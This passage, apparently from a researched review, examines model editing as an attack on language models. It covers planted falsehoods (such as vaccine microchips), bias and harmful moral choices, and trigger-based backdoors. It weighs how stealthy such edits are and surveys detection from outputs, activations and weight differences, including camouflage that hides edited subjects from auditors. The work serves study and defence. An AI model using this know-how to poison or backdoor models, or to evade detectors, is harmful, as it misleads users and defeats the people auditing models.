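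The bound is a worst case for the attacker, and real edits can be harder to find than it suggests. Sutton and colleagues made 1,000 edits from each of two benchmarks, one at a time, in Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba, which has a different architecture. In many of each model's layers, almost none of the other prompts in the benchmark activated an edit.

They conclude that a model which is easier to edit is also more vulnerable to attack. If its prompts are well spread out, an operator can correct one response without disturbing others, and an attacker can plant a malicious one in the same way. This spread controls both editability and vulnerability, so a developer can't increase one without the other.

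But "easier to edit" has an unusual meaning in that conclusion. Sutton and colleagues want an edit to change the response to only one prompt, and they count a reworded question as a different prompt, so their edits have almost no generality by design. They also show that GRACE works similarly, which fits its poor results on rewordings. An operator who wants the model to name Germany's new chancellor needs the correction to work however people ask, and the theorem doesn't show that such a correction could be hidden equally well.

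The bound also depends on where the test prompts come from. Prompts drawn from all of Wikipedia may be widely spread, but questions about one subject bunch together. If their intrinsic dimension were only 3, the limit would be $2^{-2}$, or 25%. The theorem therefore gives an attacker strong protection from a tester who asks about everything, but very little if the tester happens to ask about the right subject.

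### Planting falsehoods and harmful behaviour

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first broad tests of editing as an attack in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*. They used five open models with seven or eight billion parameters, all small and old by current standards. They compared ROME, fine-tuning of a single layer, and in-context editing, which puts the false statement in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. GPT-4 judged whether the answers matched the planted ones.

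One planted falsehood was that vaccines contain microchips. After ROME edited everyday claims like this into Llama 3 8B, the model gave the false answer to 90% of the edited questions, up from 1% before the edit. It also gave the false answer to 70% of reworded questions, up from 10%, and to 72% of questions that used another name for the subject, such as "immunizations", up from 2%. For specialist claims, such as those about bone cells, the three rates after editing were 52%, 47% and 29%.

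Chen and colleagues conclude that specialist falsehoods are generally harder to plant than everyday ones, but the results with ROME are more mixed. Two of the five models, Alpaca (53% against 45%) and Vicuna (80% against 75%), adopted specialist falsehoods more often. In all five models, however, specialist falsehoods carried over less often to another name for the subject. Obscure falsehoods may attract less suspicion, but they also seem to affect the answers to fewer of the questions people might ask.

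In the bias experiments, Chen and colleagues edited in a single prejudiced sentence and then asked the model questions about other people and situations, where the right answer was that there wasn't enough information. More surprisingly, one ROME edit expressing a gender stereotype in Llama 3 8B increased biased answers about gender and also about race, religion and sexual orientation. Each average covers only five sentences, and the effect varied a lot across them, with a standard deviation as high as 15 percentage points for ROME.

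Chen and colleagues still describe these edits as highly stealthy, because the model's scores on general benchmarks barely changed. Yet an edit about one group that changes answers about another has poor locality. Running the same bias test before and after the edit would have a good chance of revealing it, and such tests are a normal part of evaluating a model.

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, found a similar spread when they edited moral behaviour. They collected 1,001 short scenarios from ten datasets, including one in which a student has to describe each person's contribution to a group project. Some edits changed what the model would do in a scenario, such as making it claim credit for other people's work, while others changed whether it judged an action right or wrong. They tested nine open-weight models and 20 proprietary ones, which they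 could influence only through the prompt.

Editing the weights worked well for steering models towards either harmful or kind choices. Among the proprietary models, newer ones such as Claude 3.7 and o3 resisted harmful instructions better than older ones such as Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, though all four are now well behind the best models. Huang and colleagues call the models agents, but the models only answered written questions about what they would do.

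A single edit also shifted the model's moral accuracy on scenarios that the edit never mentioned. Moral accuracy is the share of scenarios in which the model makes the choice or judgment that the dataset labels correct. The shift is a failure by the researchers' own definition, because their formal goal is to change the response to the edited scenario and keep the response to every other input the same. An attacker who wants a generally less ethical model might welcome the wider effect, but it also gives a tester many more scenarios in which to detect the edit.

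### Benchmarks that hardly move

Both studies base their claims of stealth on the same four benchmarks, which Mao and colleagues used again in *EditRisk-Bench* in May 2026. The benchmarks cover true-or-false questions (BoolQ), general knowledge (NaturalQuestions), school mathematics (GSM8K) and judging whether one statement follows from another (NLI). The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama 3 8B before and after harmful edits with ROME, averaged over five edits.

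| Study and type of edit | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, misinformation | 62.4 → 61.1 | 35.8 → 35.2 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 85.0 → 85.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, harmful behaviour | 62.2 → 61.8 | 33.0 → 33.5 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 85.2 → 84.6 |
| Mao and colleagues, misinformation | 62.2 → 61.1 | 33.0 → 31.9 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 85.2 → 83.9 |

The nearly identical results of these three studies are weaker confirmation than they seem, because the studies aren't fully independent. *EditRisk-Bench*'s scores for this model after biased edits match those of Chen and colleagues to the second decimal place, including the standard deviations, and its scores after unsafe edits match those of Huang and colleagues. Its scores before editing also match Huang and colleagues', and only its misinformation results are new.

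In Chen and colleagues' experiment, biased edits with ROME had almost no effect on the NaturalQuestions score, which was 35.81 before editing and 35.88 after. *EditRisk-Bench* appears to show a rise from 33.00 to 35.88 because it combines numbers from two studies.

The GSM8K scores in *EditRisk-Bench* are too high to be ordinary accuracy. Microsoft's model card *Meta Llama 3 8B* lists 79.6% for the same instruction-tuned model. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) reports 76.0% on the full test, and *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reports 77% on a sample of 100 questions. The gap is even wider for Llama 2 7B, which scores 92.3% before editing in *EditRisk-Bench* but 25.7% on Microsoft's model card.

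The high score in Chen and colleagues' test is harder to explain because they told the model to answer only in numerals. This left no room for working through the problem and should have lowered its accuracy. Huang and colleagues gave the same instruction. Perhaps the scoring checked something easier than whether the number was right. Whatever the explanation, a score that stays at 99.6% is weak evidence that the edited model can still do mathematics.

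BoolQ can't reveal much damage to a model that scores 62% before the edit, because random guessing gets about half of its true-or-false questions right.

One edit still probably leaves most of a model's general abilities intact. A planted claim about vaccines has little to do with arithmetic, and the five-edit averages for BoolQ and NLI are consistent with this. But these benchmarks can't establish that the edit would go undetected by a test designed to look for it.

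### What nearby questions reveal

Mao and colleagues also tested locality on questions supplied with the edits, with different results. For single facts, these questions appear to come from RippleEdits, whose questions stay close to the edited subject. The table gives the results in per cent. IKE is an in-context editor that puts examples of the new fact in the prompt.

| Editor | Llama 3 8B: edit success | Llama 3 8B: locality | Llama 2 7B: edit success | Llama 2 7B: locality |
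|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.1 | 41.7 | 83.2 | 65.4 |
| MEMIT | 72.1 | 36.8 | 83.4 | 63.7 |
| IKE | 60.3 | 64.1 | 69.8 | 32.4 |
| WISE | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |

ROME's misinformation edits lowered Llama 3 8B's BoolQ score by about one point, but they preserved only 41.7% of the answers in the locality test. The small drop in BoolQ did not reveal the damage to answers near the edit. If each nearby answer had an independent 58.3% chance of changing, someone who asked five such questions would have a 98.7% chance of seeing at least one change. But they would need the original model for comparison and a reason to ask about that subject.

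This signal depends on the editor. With WISE, every answer in the locality test stayed the same, so neither the five questions nor fifty would have revealed the edit. Of these results, WISE's best support Youssef and colleagues' view, because WISE planted the false answer every time on Llama 3 8B without the side effects that would have revealed a ROME edit.

But anyone who inspects the downloaded files can easily notice WISE's side memory, so an attacker would have to control the system that runs the model or hope that nobody looks.

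Mao and colleagues don't discuss this because they class WISE as in-context editing, along with IKE. That affects their broader conclusion that in-context editing is a more effective attack than weight editing and disturbs unrelated knowledge less. WISE's perfect locality scores account for much of the difference in locality. IKE, unlike WISE, works through the prompt, and its locality on Llama 2 7B was only about half of ROME's.

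How much a single weight edit disturbs nearby answers is also unsettled, because Eskandar and colleagues used different questions in their single-edit tests and found very little change. If their result is closer to what a tester would see in practice, even questions on the right subject may miss the edit unless they include the edited fact itself.

### The trade-off between reach and concealment

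The PoisonGPT demonstration shows why a planted falsehood is hard to hide from everyone. Huynh and Hardouin made GPT-J answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon, then uploaded the model under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, which developed the original. According to the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that this wasn't the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it didn't mention the false fact. Their company was preparing to launch a tool for certifying where models come from, so it had an interest in making the danger vivid.

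In one imagined case, a school uses the edited model as a history tutor. A student asks who first set foot on the moon and gets the wrong name. This is the harm the attacker wanted, but it also gives a teacher, a parent or another student a chance to spot the lie. The model passes a test for toxic language because the test has no questions about the moon, which is also why the edit misleads nobody there.

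If a fraction $a$ of ordinary prompts draws out the planted answer, a tester who tries $N$ random prompts should expect $aN$ hits, and users who send $M$ queries should expect $aM$ false answers. Lowering $a$ therefore reduces both numbers. The table assumes that testers and users ask similar questions.

| Prompts affected | Expected hits in 10,000 random tests | False answers in 100 million queries |
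|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 10 |

To reach more people, the attacker has to accept more hits in testing. The middle row is the most worrying because ten thousand random tests would have only about a 10% chance of producing even one hit, but a popular model could give the false answer a thousand times. An edit that rarely acts can therefore still do widespread damage. Someone could notice any of those false answers but, as Youssef and colleagues point out, may take it for an ordinary mistake.

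A false answer probably looks more suspicious on a well-known subject than on a specialist one. If a model gets the moon landing wrong, the error is strange enough for someone to report. A wrong answer about bone cells would surprise few people, since models often make mistakes on specialist topics. But fewer people ask about bone cells, and those who do are more likely to know the right answer.

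Planted facts can also contradict other things the model knows. Mao and colleagues tested this with questions that require chaining several facts. After ROME edits, Llama 3 8B recalled 100% of the individual edited facts, but its accuracy on the final answers rose only from 15.6% to 21.0%. The model mostly failed to draw the consequences of the planted facts. Such a model might say that Gagarin was the first person on the moon and also that the first person on the moon was American.

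A persistent user could find that kind of contradiction without a reference model. Edits that change related answers more consistently would leave fewer contradictions, and with WISE the accuracy on final answers rose from 13.3% to 47.9%. Such edits would also change the answers to more questions, so more people would encounter the falsehood. Similarly, an edit with high generality misleads more users because the falsehood persists when questions are reworded, but this also makes it easier to find for anyone who asks about the subject.

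The trade-off is much weaker for a backdoor whose trigger the attacker supplies. In Youssef and colleagues' bank example, ordinary applicants never use the trigger, so the model treats them normally, but the attacker can use it to get their own application approved whenever they choose. The backdoor can affect almost no ordinary prompts without making the attack less useful, because the attacker doesn't need anyone else to ask a particular question.

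Sutton and colleagues' bound matters most in this case. Their edits have no generality, which would ruin a propaganda campaign but suits a backdoor well. The attacker still needs the bank to adopt the edited model and a way to get the trigger into an application, so the attack is narrower than general fears about poisoned models suggest. But if those conditions hold, a tester who sends random prompts has almost no chance of finding the backdoor.

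Locality therefore hides an edit mainly from testers who don't know where to look. Users will eventually ask a question that brings out a planted falsehood, even if nobody recognises it as one, but they may never ask one that triggers a narrow backdoor. A classifier that checks answers or internal activations for signs of editing would also need an input that triggers the edit, while a search of the weights would not.

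## Detecting edits from outputs and internal activations

Even an edit that preserves unrelated answers must change at least one answer, and the model may produce that answer in an unusual way. Several groups have trained classifiers to recognise such answers from the model's output probabilities or internal activations.

### Was this answer edited?

*Has this Fact been Edited?* defined the task of detecting edits in 2024. Given a prompt and the model's answer, a classifier must decide whether the answer comes from the model's original training or from a later edit, not whether it is true. If a model says that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon, a fact-checker can tell that this is wrong, but only an edit detector could suggest that someone edited the model to say it.

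The classifier uses the hidden state, here the vector that the model's last layer produces at the last token of the prompt, and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. It is trained with AdaBoost, a standard algorithm that combines many simple decision rules, focusing each new rule on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. The classifier needed only 126 training examples, half of them edited. The researchers used reworded prompts, because a defender wouldn't know the wording used for the edit, and left out failed edits.

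They tested GPT-J and GPT2-XL with ROME, MEMIT and two editors that use a trained helper network, MEND and MALMEN. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged answers that really were edited, with recall $R$, the share of edited answers that the classifier flagged:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Editor | GPT-J: ZsRE | GPT-J: CounterFact | GPT2-XL: ZsRE | GPT2-XL: CounterFact |
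|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |

As a control, the researchers trained the classifier on the same facts in the unedited model, where it did no better than guessing. This is good evidence that the other scores come from the edits rather than from the subjects of the questions.

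On CounterFact, most of the F1 scores for MEND and MALMEN are lower than a classifier would get by always answering "edited". About half of the test facts were edited, so that classifier would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. Using the probabilities alone raised the F1 for MEND on GPT-J from 59.4% to 76.5%, but with a recall of 96.1% and a precision of 63.5%, the classifier must also have flagged more than half of the unedited facts.

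A defender can train a classifier on their own edits to the original model and then use it on a version that someone else has fine-tuned. With ROME edits from ZsRE, a classifier trained on the original GPT2-XL scored about 95% on an instruction-tuned version, close to its 96.6% on the original. When the training edits also came from a different dataset than the test edits, scores were 83% to 91% for ROME and 70% to 77% for MEMIT. MALMEN was again the exception. Classifiers trained on its ZsRE edits scored 25.9% on CounterFact edits to GPT-J and 6.8% on those to GPT2-XL, so the second classifier missed more than nine edits in ten.

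### Why an edited answer stands out

A locate-then-edit method searches for its target value by minimising $-\log p$, where $p$ is the new answer's probability. Suppose "Friedrich Merz" has reached 50% and no other answer has more than 30%. The edit already works, but $-\log p$ is still 0.69, and the search can reduce it to 0.01 by raising the probability to 99%.

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) compared the average probability of edited answers with that of facts the model had learned in training. EMMET is a version of ROME that makes many edits at once.

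| Answers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in training | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Edited with EMMET | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Edited with MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Edited with AlphaEdit | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

None of this requires unrelated answers to change. For example, the model can assign the usual probability to Berlin as the capital of Germany and still assign an unusually high probability to its answer about the chancellor.

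An edit can also raise the probability of its answer on other questions about the same subject. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) tested GPT-J on questions that involved an edited fact but had a different answer. The average probability of the edit's answer on these questions rose from 0.27% before editing to 41.03% after ROME edits. A tester may therefore notice something odd without asking about the exact fact, as long as the question mentions its subject or relation.

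In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that ROME and MEMIT make the edited layer produce an unusually strong signal. Later attention layers respond heavily to this signal, which suppresses the original answer without erasing it. To test whether different edits work in the same way, they trained a single mask that switches off a fixed set of weights in the edited layer, between 4.5% and 15.3% of them depending on the model and editor. The mask made the model prefer the original answer again for 68% to 82% of edits that weren't used to train the mask. When they applied a mask while ROME was editing, the edit success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

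A mechanism shared by most edits would explain why a classifier trained on some edits can detect others. Holmov and colleagues didn't test AlphaEdit or editors with helper networks, so the explanation may not apply to them.

Their evidence on probability is less consistent across models. In GPT2-XL, ROME's edited answers had an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the original answers. In the three-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2, the average rose only from 0.00002 to 0.0002. Both of these numbers seem far too low for answers the model would give, so the result is hard to interpret.

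*Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence relative to accuracy, so its finding is compatible with edited answers having higher probabilities than other facts. If a model gives its edited answers an average probability of 77% and gets 95% of them right, it is underconfident by 18 points. A detector could still pick out those answers if other facts average 49%, because it only needs to compare the probabilities of edited and unedited facts.

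### Newer editors can remove the sign

Gupta and colleagues regard the high probabilities as overfitting, so they stop the search as soon as the new answer is the most probable one in all the contexts used for the edit. On Llama 3 8B, this lowered the average probability of edited answers from 0.99 to 0.61 for EMMET, from 0.77 to 0.41 for MEMIT and from 0.75 to 0.33 for AlphaEdit. The lowered values for MEMIT and AlphaEdit are below the 0.49 for facts learned in training.

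Honest operators have good reasons to adopt this change. It reduced editing time by 39% to 76%, and after 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B it raised AlphaEdit's success score from 72.7 to 88.4. The sign that reveals edits is therefore partly a flaw that developers already want to fix. KLOD, the fine-tuning editor that stops at 85%, reduces this sign less, since 85% is still well above the usual level.

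*One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) introduces SoftEdit, an editor for questions with several reasonable answers, such as what is causing a set of symptoms. The user gives each answer a probability, and SoftEdit minimises the KL divergence between that distribution and the model's. An edited answer can therefore have whatever probability the user chooses, so a detector that looks only for excessive confidence would find little evidence of the edit. SoftEdit stores its changes beside the model, however, so someone with the files could still find them.

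It is unclear whether classifiers could still recognise such edits from hidden states. Answers with an average probability of 0.33 might even stand out as too uncertain, but a classifier trained on older, overconfident edits would probably need new examples to detect them.

### Telling harmful edits from benign ones

An operator who regularly corrects a model needs to know whether an answer was edited and what type of edit it was. Li tried to identify the type, using 1,432 prompts. The dataset has four harmful types of edit (misinformation, offensive content, bias and advice that encourages harmful behaviour), although the paper's abstract gives the number as five. The other two categories are benign factual updates and unedited answers.

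Li tested four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and made the edits with GRACE, UnKE (which is designed for longer text) and a fine-tuning method called FT-M. Five of the eight classifiers used hidden states. The other three used BERT to process the prompt and the model's answer, and two of those also used output probabilities. The average F1 was 0.745. Even the best classifier mislabelled 13.82% of the answers, which Li considers too many for practical protection.

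It's doubtful how much these classifiers detect editing itself. Averaged over the three editors and four models, the BERT classifier that saw only text scored about 0.78, and the best classifier given probabilities scored about 0.80. Much of their performance could therefore come from recognising prompts that invite an insult or a stereotype.

The results for failed edits support the same conclusion. UnKE had almost no effect on GPT2-XL, which gave the new answer to 1.4% of edited prompts, the same as before editing. A classifier using hidden states still scored 0.81. Li concludes that even failed edits leave traces, which is possible, but a classifier that had learned to recognise the prompt's subject would get the same result.

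Li also ran two of the best classifiers on unedited models, for which the right label was always "unedited". The published F1 scores are mostly under 0.13, but they appear to be averages over all the categories, including those to which no answer belonged. Reversing the averaging suggests that the classifier labelled more than 70% of the answers as edited in 20 of 24 tests, though it got nearly all of them right in one test. Most of these classifiers would label an unedited model as edited, so their labels are useful only once someone has other evidence of editing.

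Detectors performed unevenly on editing methods they had not been trained on. The BERT classifier with full probability information scored 0.76 to 0.80 when trained on GRACE edits and tested on FT-M edits, but only 0.08 to 0.55 when trained on FT-M and tested on GRACE. Li considers these results promising because detectors kept at least 60% of their original performance in most tests, but a defender who doesn't know the editing method can't tell whether a detector will transfer well to it. Mao and colleagues also found that detectors generalise poorly to unseen editing methods.

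### Edits hidden in the prompt

Someone who controls a chatbot service can make in-context edits by adding text to the user's prompt without the user seeing it. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a user could detect these edits from the ten highest next-token probabilities. A simple classifier had an F1 of 86.5% on GPT2-XL, 82.8% on GPT-J and 83.0% on Llama 3.1 8B.

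The test compared questions with and without editing text in the prompt. For GPT2-XL, the editing text increased the average prompt length from 8 tokens to 877. The classifier may therefore have learned to detect any relevant passage in the prompt, true or false. A chatbot that looks up the current chancellor of Germany also adds hidden text to the prompt, so this detector might flag its correct answer.

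Youssef and colleagues also tried to reverse the edits. They trained a few artificial tokens, placed between the hidden text and the question, to make the model ignore what came before. Training minimised the KL divergence from the answer the model would have given to the question alone. On average, this restored the original first token for 79% to 83% of edited prompts on GPT-J and 82% to 85% on Llama 3.1 8B. It also changed the first token for about 14% of ordinary prompts on GPT-J and about 9% on Llama 3.1 8B. Using ordinary words instead of trained tokens worked much less well, restoring less than 1% on Llama 3.1 8B.

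A hidden prompt is easier to reverse than a change to the weights, because the model's stored knowledge is intact and deleting the text removes the edit. An operator who can read the full prompt can delete the text without needing a statistical detector. A user of someone else's service may be able to detect the edit but can't insert the artificial tokens, since that requires access to the model's internals. Locality doesn't protect such an edit in the same way, because the service can add the text to only the questions it wants to influence, leaving every other answer unchanged.

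### What a detector has to be given

Most of these detectors need examples of edits made by the same method, and many need access to hidden states. Detectors that use only output probabilities don't need hidden states, but some services withhold those probabilities too. When Li compared commercial services, OpenAI and DeepSeek supplied the 20 highest probabilities for each token, while Anthropic's Claude supplied none.

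It is harder to do without a list of facts to check. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, found an effect that appears on facts nobody edited. The test gives a model a question $q$ with a passage $c$ and compares the answer the unedited model remembered with an alternative:

$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c)$$

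How closely an unedited model follows a passage varies widely from fact to fact. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The MMLU score stayed at 62.75%, and standard locality tests looked normal. But when passages contained false claims, this spread, measured across 174 unedited facts, fell by 36%. Random weight changes of about the same size reduced it by only 2%.

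This could let a defender detect heavy editing without a list of suspect facts. But it requires the unedited model for comparison, and it doesn't show which facts changed or whether the edits were harmful. Anand's main results come from 1,000 edits, so they give little reason to expect it to detect a single planted falsehood.

A defender could look for a single edit by running a classifier over a long list of facts, but this would produce many false alarms. For ROME edits from CounterFact on GPT-J, the classifier in *Has this Fact been Edited?* had a precision of 91.2% and a recall of 90.2%. On a test set where half the facts are edited, this means it wrongly flagged about 8.7% of the unedited ones. A defender who checked 10,000 facts, only one of them edited, would expect about 870 false alarms and a 90% chance of flagging the edit. On ZsRE, where the classifier did best, there would be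 about 140 false alarms, few enough for someone to check against an encyclopaedia. The classifier would therefore save a lot of work, but only if the list included the edited fact.

This kind of detection still works when edits have good locality, and may even work better. The classifier compares edited answers with unedited ones from the same model, and the contrast is sharper when the unedited ones look normal. MEND raised the probabilities of unedited facts too, which probably helps explain why its edits were harder to identify than ROME's. However, good locality removes side effects that could have shown the defender which subject to check.

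## The case that edits can be found in the weights

An edit that changes almost none of a model's answers may still be easy to find in its weights, because searching the weights doesn't require asking the model about the edited fact.

In an extreme example from *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a small open model from Microsoft, by changing about 0.0002% of its weights. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited and original models ranked the same token first at every position, and the mean KL divergence between them was 0.000015. Tanveer then subtracted the original weights from the edited ones and measured how far each row of the changed matrices had moved. The row that moved most was 226 standard deviations above the average.

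That score seems to show how large the change was, but it mainly reflects how few rows changed. Suppose that one row of a matrix with $n$ rows moves by $x$ and the others stay still. The average movement is $x/n$ and the standard deviation is $x\sqrt{n-1}/n$, so the row's score is

$$z = \frac{x - x/n}{x\sqrt{n-1}/n} = \sqrt{n-1}$$

and $x$ cancels out. Phi-2's table of token vectors has 51,200 rows, and the square root of 51,199 is 226.3. A single changed row would get that score however little it moved. The narrowness that hides this edit from someone testing answers makes it conspicuous to someone comparing files.

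Subtracting the original weights also finds harmless changes, so a defender has to find out what a change does as well as where it is. Tanveer reports that harmless fine-tuning produced outliers too, and that two models in which the planted behaviour didn't work still scored 92 and 105. Tanveer also built a scanner that doesn't need the original weights. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious".

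### Why a weight difference exposes the subject

For locate-then-edit methods, the difference between the old and new weights shows which subjects were edited. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, derive this from the update formula. For a single edit, the change $\Delta$ is a multiple of $r\,k^\top C^{-1}$, where $k$ is the edited subject's key, $r$ is the distance its value has to move, and $C$ summarises the protected keys. Multiplying by $C$ cancels the inverse:

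$$\Delta C = c\; r\,k^\top$$

where $c$ is a number. Every row of $\Delta C$ is therefore a multiple of the subject's key, and nobody needs to know $r$ to see which way the key points. Estimating $C$ is cheap, since 100 samples of ordinary text were enough to recover the subjects of MEMIT edits.

The sentence around a subject hardly affects the subject's key, so a person's name produces nearly the same key in a sentence about their birthplace as in one about their religion. An auditor can therefore put a candidate name into any stock sentence, compute the name's key with the original model, and check whether that key points in the same direction as the rows of $\Delta C$.

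With $N$ edits made together, the rows are mixtures of $N$ keys. Singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives $N$ perpendicular directions that cover the same space, and the number of non-zero parts normally reveals how many edits there were. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, the score for a candidate key $k_c$ is

$$\rho = \frac{\|V^\top k_c\|}{\|k_c\|}$$

A key that lies entirely within the edited space scores 1. If keys pointed in random directions, an unrelated name would score about $\sqrt{N/d}$, where $N$ is the number of edits and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. For 100 edits to Llama 3 8B, that is $\sqrt{100/14{,}336}$, or about 0.08. Real keys share directions, so the gap between the two scores is probably narrower in practice.

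It is still wide enough to work. The table shows the percentage of edited subjects that Sun and colleagues recovered after 100 CounterFact edits, and compares their method with one that uses only changes in the model's outputs.

| Model | MEMIT: from weights | MEMIT: from outputs | AlphaEdit: from weights | AlphaEdit: from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 95 | 88 | 96 | 86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99 | 68 | 99 | 45 |
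| Qwen2.5-7B | 94 | 59 | 95 | 51 |

Across both benchmarks and batches of 10 to 100 edits, recovery of the edited subjects from the weights ranged from 93% to 100%. It was 100% for single ROME edits, though that test covered only five edits per model and benchmark. The candidate list held 2,000 subjects, including all the edited ones. Lengthening it to ten million names lowered recovery by at most three percentage points, so an auditor can use a very long list, provided the edited subject is on it.

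Recovering the prompt is harder. Sun and colleagues look for the prompt on which the model became much more certain after the edit, so they rely on the same overconfidence as the output-based detectors. After 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, the right prompt ranked first among 1,000 candidates for 51% of CounterFact edits and 33% of ZsRE edits. It ranked in the top 20 for 94% and 76%, respectively. Combining both steps and then querying the original model recovered the old answer within 20 tries for 74% of CounterFact edits and 42% of ZsRE edits. The prompt search would presumably work less well against an editor that keeps its new answers at ordinary probabilities, but Sun and colleagues didn't test one.

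The paper presents this as an attack on privacy. An operator might edit a model to remove someone's phone number, and anyone with both versions could then work out whose number it was. An auditor can use the same calculation to check whether an update that supposedly corrects the name of a chancellor also includes edits about vaccines. The auditor would need the weights from before and after the edit, knowledge of the editing method and a suitable list of candidate subjects. In these tests, the weights differed only because of the edits. A redistributor who also compresses or fine-tunes the model changes nearly all its weights, and it is unclear how reliably an auditor could still recover the edited subjects.

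### Camouflaging the subject

Sun and colleagues also propose a camouflage that makes the weight change point towards unrelated names while the edit still works. It is meant for operators who want to keep the subjects of their edits private, but a malicious editor could use it too.

The average rank of the true subjects in the list of 2,000 measures how well the camouflage hides them. With 100 edits, perfect recovery gives an average rank of 50.5 and guessing gives about 1,000. Without camouflage, MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B averaged 50.8 on CounterFact. Fairly strong camouflage raised the average to 394, and 96% of the edits still worked. The strongest setting raised it to 634 but lowered edit success to 91%. The same setting lowered AlphaEdit's edit success from 94% to 46%.

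A single edit, which most resembles one planted falsehood, was harder to hide. Even the strongest setting moved the subject of a ROME edit only from first place to 17th on average for CounterFact and 30th for ZsRE. An auditor could ask about the top 50 names in a few minutes. But if the list had ten million names and the relative positions stayed the same, the auditor would have to check roughly 80,000 to 150,000 of them.

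Sun and colleagues prove that the structure of the weight difference alone doesn't show whether an editor used the camouflage. Their proof doesn't cover tests of the model's behaviour. Stronger camouflage settings reduced the model's general abilities and made it say more false things about the unrelated names, so hiding the subject this way loses some locality.

### Naming the new answer

Investigators who lack the original matrix cannot subtract it from the edited one to isolate the change. For this case, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* to predict an edit's new answer from the edited matrix itself.

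They first made hundreds of single edits to a model and saved the changed matrix each time. For each training example, they put one of these matrices into the model and gave the model a fixed, meaningless input of five invented tokens. They then adjusted the weights of one layer, without changing the edited matrix, until the model gave that edit's new answer. Because the input never changed, the model could get the answer only from the matrix. Training used 600 edited matrices covering 20 relations, such as a person's mother tongue or a company's headquarters.

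The next table shows the percentage of new ROME edits on which this worked. It also includes results for a method of reversing edits, which the following section explains. The "unseen" column covers 11 relations absent from the training examples.

| Model | New answer named | New answer named, unseen relations | Original answer restored | Edited answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
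| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 87.5 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

If an edit made the model place the Louvre in Rome, the method would produce "Rome" without mentioning the Louvre. A separate classifier predicts the relation, but on Llama 3 8B it picked the right one among 30 relations only 26.6% of the time, compared with 3.6% for guessing. An investigator would know that some fact now has the answer "Rome" and would still have to find out which one, but that is a much smaller search than checking every fact the model knows.

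Two of the method's assumptions limit its use. Every matrix in the test contained an edit, so the results don't show what the method would produce for an unedited one. The tracer also never sees the original of the suspect matrix, but Youssef and colleagues made its training examples by editing the original model. Averaging those 600 matrices would nearly recover the original, and a defender who has the original can subtract it from the suspect matrix. Tracing would then mainly be useful for turning the difference into a word without a list of candidates.

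### Reversing an edit without knowing what it was

The reversal method assumes less. It needs no training examples, no original weights and no information about the edited fact. The rank-one part that ROME adds has to be strong enough to override what the model learned in training. Youssef and colleagues reasoned that it should therefore be among the largest parts in the matrix's singular value decomposition. If so, dropping the first $k$ parts should remove it:

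$$W' = \sum_{i} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{i > k} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

In GPT2-XL, the largest part of the edited matrix was almost identical to the part that ROME had added, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and removing it alone restored 87% of the original answers. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.20 because the edit was spread over several of the largest parts. Removing one part restored only 5% of the original answers, while removing 15 restored 80%.

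The figures in the table are for the best value of $k$, between 11 and 15, which a defender wouldn't know in advance. This matters little on most of the models, because the results barely change once $k$ passes about ten. A bigger assumption is that the defender knows which matrix to treat. ROME makes the rows of the edited matrix much more alike in the two older GPT models, which reveals which layer was edited, but it doesn't have this effect in Llama 3 8B.

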